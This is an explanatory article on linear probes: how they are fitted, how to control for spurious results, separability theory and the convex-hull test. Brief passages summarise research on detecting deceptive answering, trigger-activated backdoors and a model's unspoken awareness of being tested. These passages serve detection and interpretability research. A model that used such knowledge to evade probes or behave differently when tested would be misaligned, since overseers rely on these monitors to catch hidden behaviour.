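# What linear probes can read from neural network representations, and when a linear readout can certify a logical property

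## Linear probes, linear readouts and what it means to certify a property

A linear probe is a simple classifier that takes its input from inside a neural network. As the network processes a sentence or an image, each layer produces a long list of numbers. The probe multiplies those numbers by fixed weights, adds up the products and compares the total with a threshold. The result answers a yes-or-no question about the sentence or image, such as whether the text is French, the statement is true or the picture shows a lion. Researchers fit probes to find out what information a layer holds, and engineers fit them as detectors that need little computation.

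Probe results are easy to get and to overstate. A probe can classify 99 of 100 test sentences correctly and still fail on kinds of sentences that nobody tested. That is often tolerable, but not when someone wants to use the probe's output to establish a logical fact, such as that two properties hold together or that one follows from the other. Such a fact concerns every case of a stated kind, including cases that were not in the test.

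### From an activation to a half-space

An activation is the vector of numbers h that one layer produces for one input. In a language model, a layer produces one activation at each token (a word or piece of a word), so anyone building a probe for text must also choose which token's activation to use. The last token of the prompt is a common choice.

In a transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, the usual place to take activations from is the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe it as a shared channel to which every layer adds. A layer takes the running vector and adds two updates, one from its attention module, which moves information between token positions, and one from its multilayer perceptron, which transforms each position by itself:

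new h = old h + attention update + perceptron update

The activation after layer 20 is therefore the embedding of the input plus forty updates.

A linear readout turns an activation h into a single number, w·h + b. The list w contains one weight for each entry of h, w·h is the sum of the entries of h, each multiplied by its weight, and b is a constant. With h = (2, −1, 3), w = (0.5, 1, −0.2) and b = 0.4, the readout is 1 − 1 − 0.6 + 0.4 = −0.2. A linear probe is a linear readout with weights fitted to labelled examples, plus a threshold. The threshold can be included in b, so the rule is "yes if w·h + b > 0", and the result for the activation above is "no".

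The activations where the readout is exactly 0 form a hyperplane, which is a line if h has two entries, a plane if it has three, and a higher-dimensional flat boundary if it has more. The activations on one side form a half-space, and all of them get a yes. The weights w set the hyperplane's orientation, and b shifts it without rotating it.

The activations that get a yes from a linear probe form a half-space, which is convex, meaning that it contains the whole segment between any two of its points. If activations p and q both get a yes, their readouts are positive. At the point tp + (1 − t)q, with t between 0 and 1, the readout equals t times the readout of p plus (1 − t) times the readout of q. This weighted average of two positive numbers is positive, so every point on the segment also gets a yes. The no-side is convex by the same argument. Convexity holds however much training data is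 used, and many of a linear probe's limits follow from it. A property is separable when some hyperplane has all its positive cases on one side and all its negative cases on the other.

### Where probes came from, and the hypothesis behind them

The name "linear probe" goes back to Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. They attached a separate linear classifier to each layer of an image-recognition network and trained it to predict the image's class without changing the network. They compared the probes to thermometers that measure the temperature at many places at once. In ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, a probe on the raw pixels misclassified 99% of validation images, a probe after the first block 94%, and a probe after the last block 31%. The error fell with depth except for one small rise.

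That looks paradoxical, because a later layer cannot contain more information about the image than an earlier one. Alain and Bengio explained it by comparing a picture of a lion with a printout of the image file's bytes. The printout contains everything the picture does, but only the picture helps someone who has to escape the lion. Similarly, a network's layers rearrange information until a weighted sum can extract it. Low probe accuracy therefore does not show that the information is missing.

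The linear representation hypothesis generalises such results to the claim that networks represent concepts as directions in activation space, so that a weighted sum of activations can measure how strongly a concept is present. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) distinguishes a strong version, in which all features a network uses have such directions, from a weak version, in which some do. Counterexamples to the strong version have accumulated. For example, several language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. The weak version is so loose that hardly any finding could refute it.

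Their remedy is to tie every claim to one model, one location in it, one feature and one dataset. The choice of feature alone can determine whether a probe succeeds. In an experiment that Lee and colleagues recount, probes on a small model that had learned the board game Othello told white stones from black ones with only 62–75% accuracy, but probes that told "my stone" from "your stone" reached 99%.

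In *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) argue that a weighted sum of activations can read features from a nonlinear transformer because of its architecture. Transformers pass information along through linear maps, mainly in attention and in the final step that scores the next token, and whatever those maps recover has to lie in a fixed subspace. In one test, they gave a small transformer a nonlinear output stage and trained it on division modulo 97. The model reached about 95% accuracy, while a linear probe on the same activations reached about 20%. By definition, their theorem covers only features that a linear map recovers, so it doesn't show how many features of interest a linear map can recover.

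A network can store a feature as a direction without a linear readout being able to recover it. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) distinguish linear representation, where the activation is a sum of fixed vectors weighted by the feature values, from linear accessibility, where a linear readout can recover each value. If at most k of m features are present at a time, a nonlinear decoder can recover them all from on the order of k·log(m/k) neurons. Linear readouts need at least on the order of (k²/log k)·log(m/k) neurons, because every other feature that is present adds a little interference to the readout.

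### Two features on a square

As a toy example, suppose an activation has only two entries, x1 and x2, each ranging from 0 to 1, so the possible activations fill the unit square. Feature A holds when x1 > 0.5, and feature B holds when x2 > 0.5. For instance, x1 might measure how French a text is, and x2 how much it resembles a question. A text that mixes French and English might have x1 = 0.6.

In the idealised case, each feature is either on or off, so only the four corners occur. A domain is the stated set of inputs or activations that a claim covers, so the corners and the full square are different domains. At the corners, the logical combinations are as follows.

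| (x1, x2) | A | B | not A | A and B | A xor B | if A then B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | no | no | yes | no | no | yes |
| (0, 1) | no | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| (1, 0) | yes | no | no | no | yes | no |
| (1, 1) | yes | yes | no | yes | no | yes |

Negation, "not A", swaps yes and no. The conjunction "A and B" holds when both do. Exclusive or (XOR) holds when exactly one of the two does. No linear probe gets XOR right at all four corners, one for each combination of answers to A and B.

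Entailment, by contrast, is a property of a whole domain, not of a single case. A entails B on a domain when B holds in every case where A holds, which means that the last column of the table has a yes in every row that belongs to the domain. A does not entail B on the domain of all four corners, because A holds and B fails at (1, 0). Without that corner, A entails B. For example, "it is a dog" entails "it is a mammal" because every dog is a mammal, so the row (1, 0) never occurs.

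### Decoding, use and guarantee

People who report a successful probe may be claiming that the property can be decoded on a sample, that the network uses it, or that the probe's output is guaranteed to be correct throughout a domain. Evidence for one claim does not carry over to the others.

To say that a readout decodes a property is to make a claim about its average performance. Lee and colleagues propose a formal version, which requires the readout's expected error over a stated distribution of inputs to stay below a tolerance. Accuracy on fresh examples is evidence that the readout meets this requirement, given suitable controls and baselines.

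A network uses the information a probe reads if that information affects its later computation, which can be tested by changing the activations. One method removes each activation's component along the probe's weights, replacing h with h − (w·h/|w|²)w, and checks whether the network's behaviour changes. If it does, the removed component probably mattered. Barez and colleagues warn that if the behaviour does not change, the network may hold a second copy of the information elsewhere.

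Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, took such a test further with a probe for true and false statements in the language model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, which they had instructed to answer deceptively. They split activations into 16,384 learned directions and ranked these twice, by alignment with the probe's weights and by how sensitive the model's choice between "True" and "False" was to them. The two top-100 lists shared 12 directions, where chance would give fewer than one. Deleting directions that appeared on both lists changed the model's answer on 13 to 27% of statements. Deleting the same number that only the probe weighted heavily changed it on 6%, and deleting random ones changed it on 1%. The experiment covers one model on one task, and the directions that only the probe weighted heavily still had more effect than random ones. But it shows that a probe's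 largest weights are a poor guide to what drives the output.

Decodability and causal effect can differ in both directions. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined image transformers that count objects. In the middle layers, swapping in activations from another image at the positions that show the objects changed the answer, although probes could recover little about the count there. In the final layer, probes recovered the count from those positions, but the same swap no longer affected the answer. The causal effect also varies between models. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) reports that relations between a concept and its parent category were linearly decodable in all four models studied, but in Qwen3 14B the directions only weakly affected the words it predicted.

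When a probe is used as a detector, it may not matter whether the network uses the information the probe reads. The detector needs only a difference between the two sets of activations. Barez and colleagues describe a linear detector for language models with a hidden harmful behaviour that a trigger sets off. It reached an AUROC above 0.99, where AUROC is the chance that a random positive case scores above a random negative one (0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking). That score was measured only on the triggers that the researchers tried.

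A guarantee must hold for every input, not just on average. Garg and colleagues define recovery this way, requiring the readout to come within ε of the feature's value on every input in a stated set. For a yes-or-no property, an ε-accurate readout is within ε of 1 when the property holds and within ε of 0 when it does not. If ε is below one half, a threshold at one half classifies every input in the set correctly. In the limiting case, where ε is 0, the readout is exact and returns 1 or 0 with no error.

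A perfect test score does not guarantee that a probe is correct everywhere on the square. Suppose fitting produces a probe for A that outputs yes when x1 + 0.1·x2 > 0.55. Computing the sum at each of the four corners proves that the probe is right at all of them. On the full square, it is wrong in two thin triangles along the boundary, which make up 2.5% of the area. If we tested it on fifty points drawn uniformly at random from the square, all fifty would miss the triangles about 28% of the time, and the probe would get a perfect score.

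### Certificates, soundness and completeness

Suppose a host wants to seat her guests at two tables so that no two people who have quarrelled share a table. If a friend says this is possible, she can ask him for a seating plan and check it against the list of quarrels. The plan is a certificate, a proof that she can check without trusting the person or program that found it.

A "no" answer can also have a certificate, such as a ring of an odd number of guests in which each has quarrelled with the next. The tables have to alternate around the ring, so the last guest ends up at the same table as the first, even though they have quarrelled. McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues (2010) use this problem, stated as colouring a graph with two colours, as their opening example in *Certifying Algorithms*. They add that the host only has to understand why this ring makes this guest list impossible, and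 doesn't need to know that every impossible list contains such a ring.

A check is sound if it approves only cases that have the property, and complete if it approves all of them. The friend is sound if he says yes only when he has a valid plan, and incomplete if he sometimes gives up on a long guest list that has one. A friend who says yes to every list is complete but no help. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, point out that a search for counterexamples is complete but not sound if it approves every network for which it finds none. Approving a probe because it made no errors on a test set works the same way. It never rejects a perfect probe, but in the example above it approves a flawed one 28% of the time.

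The fitted probe is neither sound nor complete as a check for A on the square. It outputs yes at (0.48, 1), where A fails, and no at (0.52, 0), where A holds. Raising its threshold from 0.55 to 0.6 makes it sound, and the proof takes one line: if x1 + 0.1·x2 > 0.6 and x2 is at most 1, then x1 > 0.5. This proof is a certificate that anyone can check without knowing where the weights came from. However, the new probe is less accurate than the fitted one. It misses cases such as (0.55, 0) and is wrong on 5% of the square, twice as much as before.

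The proof relies on the limits of the domain, and it fails if x2 can reach 2. It also relies on A being defined in terms of x1. Real networks do not automatically provide either of these. Nobody has a definition of "the statement is true" in terms of activations, so a certificate for a truth probe would have to establish the link between activations and the property in some other way.

A proof about w·h + b may also fail to hold on a computer, because the proof is about real numbers and computers round. In double precision, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ can come out as 0, while reordering it as 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1. Szász and colleagues used such differences to build networks that behave well in exact arithmetic but misbehave on particular hardware or software settings, and every verifier they tested missed the problem. For a single weighted sum, it is enough to require a margin around the threshold wider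 than the worst rounding error. For whole networks running where the order of operations can vary, they knew of no sound verifier.

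## How to fit a linear probe and tell whether its result means anything

A probe's score must reflect the property of interest before anyone can prove that the probe's outputs are correct. Fitting the weights takes seconds, but most of the work is choosing the examples and ruling out other explanations for a good score.

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) carefully carried out the whole procedure in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* They gave language models a list of premises and a candidate conclusion, and asked whether the conclusion follows, YES or NO. Half of the 1,200 candidate conclusions were valid. The probe had to predict the correct verdict from an activation, regardless of the model's own answer.

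### Choosing the layer, the token and the examples

The choice of layer can decide the result. Villuri and colleagues got an AUROC of at most 0.60 up to layer 4 of Qwen3-0.6B, the smallest model they tested, and about 0.95 from layer 16 on. In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) found that a direction separating correct from incorrect answers worked best 56–70% of the way through the network in the five models they tested. But in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, Hai and Li (2026) probed for the gender, race, religion or age group that a sentence mentions, and their probes often did best at layer 1 or 2 and never at the last layer. Single words such as "woman" reveal the group, and early layers still carry those words almost unchanged.

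It makes sense to try a probe on each layer, but if you try thirty layers and report the best test score, your choice of layer is partly luck. Villuri and colleagues chose the layer using only training data, and *LUMOS* (2026) uses a separate development set.

Which token the probe reads matters as much. In *Language Models Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2025) detected a model's errors better than earlier methods did by reading the tokens that contain the exact answer. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), probes for whether a model judges a prompt to be a test worked best just before the model began to reason, where the best probe had a median AUROC of 0.661 across four benchmarks. Further into the reasoning, scores were near chance on two of the four.

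The examples should be balanced between the two classes, because if 83% of them are negative, a probe that always outputs "no" is 83% accurate. The examples should also come in pairs that differ in the property and in as little else as possible, because fitting picks up any difference between the classes, intended or not. *LUMOS* uses each question twice, once with a correct answer and once with an incorrect one. Villuri and colleagues made each invalid conclusion from a valid one with a single edit. They usually reversed a statement, but sometimes they only swapped two nouns, so both versions contained exactly the same words.

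Pairing can make the task much easier than it will be in use. Hai and Li built pairs like "He is a doctor" and "She is a doctor", and their probes reached an AUROC of 1.000 in all 24 combinations of six models and four attributes. But when only 30% of the sentences mentioned the attribute, the same kind of probe scored between 0.67 and 0.73.

### Splitting by topic

Activations from similar texts resemble each other, so a random split puts near-copies of training examples into the test set, and the probe can score well by matching them to those examples. Keeping related examples on the same side of the split prevents this. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) keeps all activations from the same question in the same fold. Villuri and colleagues had 30 proof structures, each written in 20 subject areas. They trained on 29 structures, tested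 on the one left out, and repeated this 30 times.

How much a random split inflates a probe's score depends on the data. Hai and Li split the same examples both ways, and random splitting raised the AUROC by at most 0.011. But their sentences combined every attribute with every context, so the context did not predict the label. They warn that this is not guaranteed in ordinary text.

A harder test is to try the probe on a different kind of data, and many probes fail it. One direction from the evaluation-awareness experiments scored 0.931 on one benchmark, but its median score across all four benchmarks was 0.485, slightly worse than guessing. Armstrong and colleagues fitted a direction on school science questions and used it to choose sentence endings. It did 11 to 27 percentage points worse than choosing by the model's own probabilities.

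### Three ways to choose the weights

Researchers usually standardise the activations first, by subtracting each entry's mean and dividing by its standard deviation, both computed on the training data. There are then three common ways to get w and b.

Logistic regression turns the readout into a probability p:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Logistic regression picks the w and b that minimise the average of −log p over the positive examples and −log(1 − p) over the negative ones, plus a penalty λ|w|², where p is the predicted probability that an example is positive. It assumes nothing about the shape of the two classes, and it gives a probability as well as a predicted class. Without the penalty, the weights would grow without limit whenever a hyperplane separates the training data perfectly, because scaling up w and b would always lower the loss.

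The difference of class means needs no optimisation:

w = μ₁ − μ₀

Here μ₁ is the average activation of the positive examples and μ₀ that of the negative ones. Putting the threshold halfway between them gives b = −w·(μ₁ + μ₀)/2. This method works with very little data: using 50 questions, Armstrong and colleagues found a direction that came within 2.1 percentage points of a logistic regression on the same activations. The choice of negative examples matters a great deal. When they subtracted activations for the question with no answer, rather than with wrong answers, accuracy in the model Gemma-2-2B fell from 66.5% to 27.6%, where guessing gives 25%. That direction mostly tracked whether the prompt contained an answer at all.

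The Fisher direction corrects the difference of means for noise:

w = Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀)

The matrix Σ is the covariance within the classes, which measures how much each entry varies and which entries vary together. Suppose activations have two entries that are normally distributed within each class, each with variance 1 and with a correlation of 0.9. The class means differ by 1 in the first entry and by 0 in the second. The difference of means is (1, 0), which gives the second entry no weight and has an AUROC of 0.76. The Fisher direction is proportional to (1, −0.9), which subtracts most of the noise that the two entries share and raises the AUROC to 0.95. The second entry gets a large weight although it has no connection with the property, which is one reason not to read a probe's weights as showing where the property is stored.

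If both classes are normally distributed, with means μ₀ and μ₁ and the same covariance Σ, no classifier beats the Fisher direction. Hai and Li give its AUROC as Φ(s/√2), where s² = (μ₁ − μ₀)·Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀) measures how far apart the classes are relative to the noise, and Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below x. For activations with 4,096 entries, Σ has about 8.4 million distinct values, far too many to estimate from a few hundred examples without some correction. Hai and Li simulated 300 activations with 768 entries and no difference between the classes. The naive estimate of s was 3.24, which would correspond to an AUROC of 0.99. Estimating the means on two separate halves of the data brought it down to 0.50.

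### Why perfect training accuracy can be empty

With enough entries per activation, a hyperplane can separate almost any labelling, including one made by coin flips. Thomas Cover published the exact count in 1965. If n points lie in general position in d dimensions, which here means that no hyperplane contains more than d of them, the number of labellings that a hyperplane can separate is

2 · Σ C(n − 1, i), summed from i = 0 to d

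where C(n − 1, i) is the number of ways to choose i things out of n − 1. For the four corners of the unit square, n = 4 and d = 2, and the formula gives 2·(1 + 3 + 3) = 14 of the 16 labellings. The missing two are exclusive or and its negation.

Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, gives a short proof that adds one point at a time. Take a labelling of the existing points that some hyperplane separates. The new point can always get at least one of the two labels. It can get either one if a separating hyperplane passes exactly through it, because a tiny shift then puts it on whichever side we like. Requiring a hyperplane to pass through a given point uses up one degree of freedom, so these labellings are as numerous as the separable labellings in d − 1 dimensions. The count for n + 1 points in d dimensions is therefore the count for n points in d dimensions plus the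 count for n points in d − 1 dimensions, and repeating this step leads to the formula. (Orhan counts hyperplanes through the origin. The constant b acts as one extra dimension.)

Llama-3.1-8B has activations with d = 4,096 entries. For up to 4,097 points, the sum includes every term and equals 2ⁿ⁻¹, so all 2ⁿ labellings are separable. A probe fitted to 4,000 examples can therefore get every one right even if the labels are random. For 8,194 points, the sum includes exactly half of the terms, so half of all labellings are separable. The separable share falls from about 98% at 8,000 points to about 0.05% at 8,500. Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, described this as a capacity of two random patterns per adjustable weight. A probe here has 4,097 adjustable weights, counting b.

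In Hai and Li's datasets where 30% of the sentences mentioned the attribute, the other 70% had random labels, which nothing in the text could predict. The training AUROC was still close to 1.

Cover also calculated how often, after a perfect separation, the next point could fall on either side depending on which separating hyperplane is chosen. By his formula, this happens for about 98% of the separable labellings of 8,194 points in 4,096 dimensions, and for about half with 12,288 points. He notes that the calculation ignores the way real categories cluster. Real activations do cluster, which is why probes generalise at all, but the evidence that a probe generalises has to come from held-out examples, not from its training score.

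Chance can produce a good held-out score too. With 300 test examples, half of them positive, the AUROC of a worthless probe varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.033, so one in twenty such probes exceeds 0.555. Cross-validation (testing on each part, or fold, of the data in turn after training on the rest) increases the variation because the folds depend on each other. Hai and Li ran their whole procedure on pure noise and chose to multiply the standard deviation by a safety factor of 1.4, which raises the 0.555 threshold to 0.577. Treating five reshufflings of the same data as five independent experiments produced false positives 22–37% of the time instead of 5%.

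### Controls that expose a false result

A held-out score well above chance shows that something in the activations predicts the label. It could be the property itself, the words of the text, or an accidental pattern in the dataset. Each control either rules out one explanation or measures how much of the score that explanation could account for alone.

Control tasks, which John Hewitt and Percy Liang introduced in 2019, measure how much a probe can memorise. For a task such as labelling parts of speech, they give each word in the vocabulary a fixed random label, so "dog" might always be a 3. The network can't represent these labels, so a probe can only learn them by memorising each word's label. If it does almost as well on the random labels as on the real ones, its real score may also come from memorisation. The gap between the two scores, which they call selectivity, is more informative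 than the real score alone.

Random labels can also check the experimental set-up. Hai and Li trained classifiers on only their neutral sentences, using the arbitrary labels assigned to them, and found no signal in 72 tests, so their procedure did not leak labels. When they relabelled the neutral sentences about professions by whether men or women dominate the profession, a linear probe reached an AUROC of 1.000, which shows that nominally neutral sentences can still differ systematically in their activations.

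Fitting the probe to an untrained network, with the same architecture and random weights, shows how well it can do when the network has learned nothing. Different words still produce different activations there, so a probe can often detect words that correlate with the label. Shuffling the trained network's weights within each layer serves the same purpose and keeps the weights at realistic sizes. If the probe does as well on these networks as on the trained one, its result is not evidence of anything the network learned in training.

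A quicker check is to probe the last token's activation before the first layer has run. That activation depends only on the token itself, which is the same in every prompt if the prompts follow a template, so the probe has to score 0.5. Anything higher points to a mistake. Villuri and colleagues got exactly 0.500 in the 4B and 8B models. A high score at layer 1 or 2, as in the bias study, suggests that the probe mostly detects words.

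A text-only classifier, which never sees the network being probed, may count words, measure lengths or use an off-the-shelf text encoder. In Villuri and colleagues' logic task, word overlap between premises and conclusion gave an AUROC of 0.759 and a general-purpose encoder gave 0.642, compared with 0.964 for the probe. When they removed the premises from the prompt, making the conclusion impossible to check, a probe still scored 0.817 because edited sentences often sound less plausible. For edits that only swapped the roles of two nouns, the score was 0.592 without premises and 0.915 with them. That gap is the best evidence that the probe reads something about the inference.

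Probes don't always outperform text features in this comparison. When the models had to write conclusions themselves, ten features of the visible answer, such as its length and completeness, predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.947 in the 4B model, compared with 0.818 for the probe. These models mostly failed by writing fragments, which can be detected without examining the network's activations. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result. Activations improved the prediction of whether an answer was correct by at most about 3 percentage points over features of the prompt, which was within the noise between folds. A probe for whether a question was about something after the model's training cutoff was 98.2% accurate, but text features alone reached up to 95.2%, mainly from the year in the question.

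*Structured but Silent* (2026) compared a probe with a classifier that counts words. Both classified what kind of capability a request calls for, on 220 requests with deliberately misleading wording. The probe was right about the disguised aspect 79% of the time, and the word-counting classifier 62%.

### Hidden states against the model's own answer

A probe is unnecessary if the model already outputs the information, but how to measure what the model outputs is less obvious. Qwen3-0.6B answered YES to all 1,200 of Villuri and colleagues' questions, so its accuracy was exactly 50%. Compared with that, the probe's AUROC of 0.964 on the same questions looks like strong evidence of hidden knowledge.

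A language model scores every possible next word before it picks one. The score for YES minus the score for NO, called the margin, is a linear readout of the final activation, using weights the model already has. The margin had an AUROC of 0.887, meaning it was usually higher for valid conclusions than for invalid ones, but it was always positive, so the model always answered YES. Moving the threshold from zero to a value fitted on other proof structures raised accuracy to 81%. Putting four worked examples in the prompt had nearly the same effect, mainly by shifting the margins.

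| | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's written answer (accuracy) | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Margin between YES and NO (AUROC) | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| Linear probe (AUROC) | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| Margin with one fitted threshold (accuracy) | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |

The probe's advantage over the margin shrinks from 0.076 to 0.008 as the models grow. The 8B model's written answers are worse than the 4B model's because 113 of them contained neither YES nor NO.

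To test whether the comparison would falsely indicate hidden knowledge, Villuri and colleagues added a task about an ant walking on a grid, in which the candidate answer alone doesn't reveal whether it is correct. On long walks, both the margin (0.54) and the probe (0.58) scored close to chance. On short walks, the margin scored 0.59 and the probe 0.70. The tasks are synthetic and the models small, but other evidence is consistent with these results. In *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, Carmichael (2026) found that controlling for the model's confidence in its output removed an average of 60.3% of the probe signal across 14 models.

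Armstrong and colleagues found much larger gains from hidden states when they tested five models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions. For each of 50 training questions, they subtracted the average activation for the wrong answers from the activation for the correct one, then averaged these differences into one direction. On new questions, they chose the answer whose activation had the largest projection onto this direction. The baseline was to choose the answer with the highest probability per token. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, accuracy rose by 10 to 32 percentage points, for example from 41% to 61% in Qwen-2.5-1.5B. On TruthfulQA, where the wrong answers are popular misconceptions, it rose from 29–40% to 72–81%.

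I would put part of this difference down to the baselines.

The probability a model gives an answer depends on how common the answer's wording is as well as on whether the answer is correct, and Villuri and colleagues recommend correcting for wording before crediting a probe. A direction fitted on TruthfulQA may also pick up a cautious style that the dataset's correct answers share. The gain did not carry over to free-form answers. When Armstrong and colleagues used the science direction to choose among five model-written answers to each trivia question, accuracy was 35.3%, compared with 36.0% for the model's default answer and 46.7% for a perfect chooser.

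### Linear or non-linear probes

A non-linear probe, such as a small neural network, can draw curved boundaries. Researchers have long disagreed about whether to use one, and Davies and Khakzar (2024) set out both sides in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*. Supporters of linear probes argue that a flexible probe can memorise a task whatever network it reads, so its accuracy may reflect the probe more than the network. If a network represents A and B separately, a non-linear probe can also compute "A xor B" from them itself, even if the network never does.

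Supporters of non-linear probes reply that networks are non-linear and that only the final layer has to make its classes linearly separable, so a linear probe can miss information that later layers use. For example, some models arrange the days of the week in a circle. Within the plane of the circle, a straight line can separate Monday from the other days, but it can't separate Monday, Wednesday and Friday from the rest. But a low linear score may only mean that the feature was badly chosen, as with the white and black stones in Othello.

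Hai and Li compared a linear probe with two nonlinear ones: a kernel classifier, which compares each activation with the training examples, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) with one hidden layer. They tested 72 settings with 300 examples each, covering six models, four attributes and three shares of sentences that mention the attribute (10%, 30% and 100%). The kernel classifier's AUROC was lower than the linear probe's by a median of 0.068, and the MLP's by 0.015. The MLP's AUROC was more than 0.005 higher than the linear probe's in 4 settings, three of them on the older model BERT-base, and the kernel classifier's was in none. The linear probe detected the attribute in 69 settings, the MLP in 53 and the kernel classifier in 46.

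Their theory explains why flexibility helps so little here. Let α be the share of sentences that mention the attribute, and pick a random positive and a random negative example. Both mention it with probability α², and the best probe then ranks them correctly with probability Φ(s/√2). Exactly one mentions it with probability 2α(1 − α). Neutral sentences lie halfway between the classes in the model, so the chance of a correct ranking drops to Φ(s/(2√2)). If neither mentions it, the ranking is a coin flip. The highest possible AUROC is therefore

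α²·Φ(s/√2) + 2α(1 − α)·Φ(s/(2√2)) + (1 − α)²/2

For α = 0.3 and well-separated classes, the formula gives 0.09 + 0.42 + 0.245 = 0.755, a little above the measured 0.67–0.73. Under the model's assumptions, no classifier can exceed 0.755, because the missing information isn't in the text. Over all 24 combinations, the formula's median error was 0.015.

A probe can also fail because it has too few examples. With 300 sentences, even the best probe cannot reliably detect an attribute that fewer than about 5% of them mention. A null result in that case reflects a weak test and is not evidence that the model is unbiased. Linear probes can also do worse when the activations lie on a curved surface. On a sphere, for example, the straight-line distance that a linear probe relies on can never exceed the diameter, however far apart the classes are along the surface. A non-linear probe could in principle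 follow the surface, but in simulations with noise in every direction, none recovered what the linear probe lost.

The study covers attributes that single words reveal, and small samples, which favour simple probes. A non-linear probe could do better on a property that a network stores in a curved form, given plenty of data. A linear probe is still the sensible default, with a non-linear one to check whether it misses something. It is also the better choice for anyone who wants a guarantee, because the region it classifies as "yes" is a half-space, which is far easier to prove things about than a curved region.

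### Testing use by changing the activations

None of these controls shows that the network uses the property. Showing that requires intervening on the representation, and the direction that best predicts a property is often the wrong one to intervene on.

In the earlier example with two correlated entries, the Fisher direction (1, −0.9) gave the best readout. If we delete every activation's component along it, the class means still differ by about (0.45, 0.50), and a new probe on what is left has an AUROC of 0.63. If the network's behaviour stays the same after this deletion, the network may be using what is left. Deleting the component along the difference of means, (1, 0), makes the two means equal, and a logistic regression fitted afterwards does best with all its weights at zero. It is worth refitting a probe after every deletion, and some methods repeat the two steps until no linearly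 readable information is left.

Deletion can also disrupt the model in ways unrelated to the property. If activations normally have a large component along w, setting it to zero moves them outside the range that later layers normally receive. Replacing the component with its average over the dataset avoids this. Deleting components of similar size along random directions shows how much disruption to expect from any deletion.

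The alternative is to shift the activation by replacing h with h + c·w for some number c. This changes the readout by c·|w|², so c = −2(w·h + b)/|w|² turns a readout of 3 into −3. If the network uses the property, its behaviour should change in the way predicted in advance, and more strongly for larger shifts. Here too the difference of means is the safer choice. Adding it turns a typical negative activation into a typical positive one, whereas a shift along (1, −0.9) also lowers the second entry, which isn't lower in real positive cases. Lee and colleagues note that the theory connecting the direction that measures a concept with the direction that changes it applies only to the last layer. In the middle of a network, each direction needs its own test.

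An intervention can also supply the labels. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* copies one activation from a run in which the model writes out its reasoning into a run in which it must answer immediately. This produces the correct answer for 17% of the activations in Llama 3.1 8B and 28% in Qwen 2.5 7B, and the probe has to predict which ones. A good score means that the probe can pick out activations that affect the answer. Testing whether the effect runs along the probe's own direction still requires shifting activations along that direction or deleting it from them.

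## How to test whether a hyperplane can separate a property

When a linear probe scores badly, either it was fit poorly or no weights could have separated the cases. For a finite list of cases, a geometric test can distinguish between these two causes.

### The convex-hull test

The convex hull of a set of points is the set of all their weighted averages, with weights that are at least 0 and add up to 1. For nails in a board, it is the region inside a rubber band stretched around them. A property is separable on a finite set of cases exactly when the convex hulls of the positive and negative cases share no point.

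No linear probe can classify every case correctly if there is a common point z, because z is a weighted average of positive cases and also of negative cases. The readout of a weighted average is the weighted average of the readouts, so a probe that classified every case correctly would have to give z a readout that is both above 0 and at most 0.

If the hulls don't meet, take the closest pair of points, p in the positive hull and n in the negative hull, and set w = p − n. The hyperplane perpendicular to w and halfway between p and n separates the positive cases from the negative ones. If a positive case were nearer to the hyperplane than p, or beyond it, a small step from p towards that case would stay inside the positive hull and end closer to n, which contradicts the choice of p. The same argument works for n. Bennett and Bredensteiner (2000) point out in *Duality and Geometry in SVM Classifiers*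 that finding these two points is equivalent to finding the separating hyperplane with the widest margin.

If a hyperplane separates the property, its weights are the certificate. If no hyperplane does, the certificate is a point written both as a weighted average of cases with the property and as a weighted average of cases without it. Anyone can check this by recomputing the two averages, without knowing how many probes someone tried. In d dimensions, d + 2 cases in total are always enough to write out such a point.

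The test takes a few lines of code. Skaf (2005), in a worked example for the textbook *Convex Optimization* by Boyd and Vandenberghe, asks a solver for weights that give every positive case a readout of at least 1 and every negative case a readout of at most −1. These thresholds don't rule out any separating hyperplane, because we can scale up any weights that separate the cases until they meet the thresholds. If no solution exists, a standard solver can also return the averaging weights for which the weighted average of the positive cases and that of the negative cases are the same point.

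By Cover's count, passing the test on activations from a real network is uninformative when there are fewer examples than entries per activation. Failing it is conclusive for those examples and labels, but a single mislabelled example can cause the failure. To deal with outliers, Bennett and Bredensteiner shrink the hulls by limiting how much any one example can contribute to the weighted averages that form each hull. They proved that this is equivalent to a standard way of fitting a linear classifier that tolerates some errors.

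### XOR, and how quickly separable properties become rare

On the four corners of the unit square, simple weights work for "A and B", for "A or B" (at least one holds) and for "if A then B". The table gives the readout at each corner, where a positive number means yes.

| Property | Readout | (0, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | x1 + x2 − 1.5 | −1.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
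| A or B | x1 + x2 − 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
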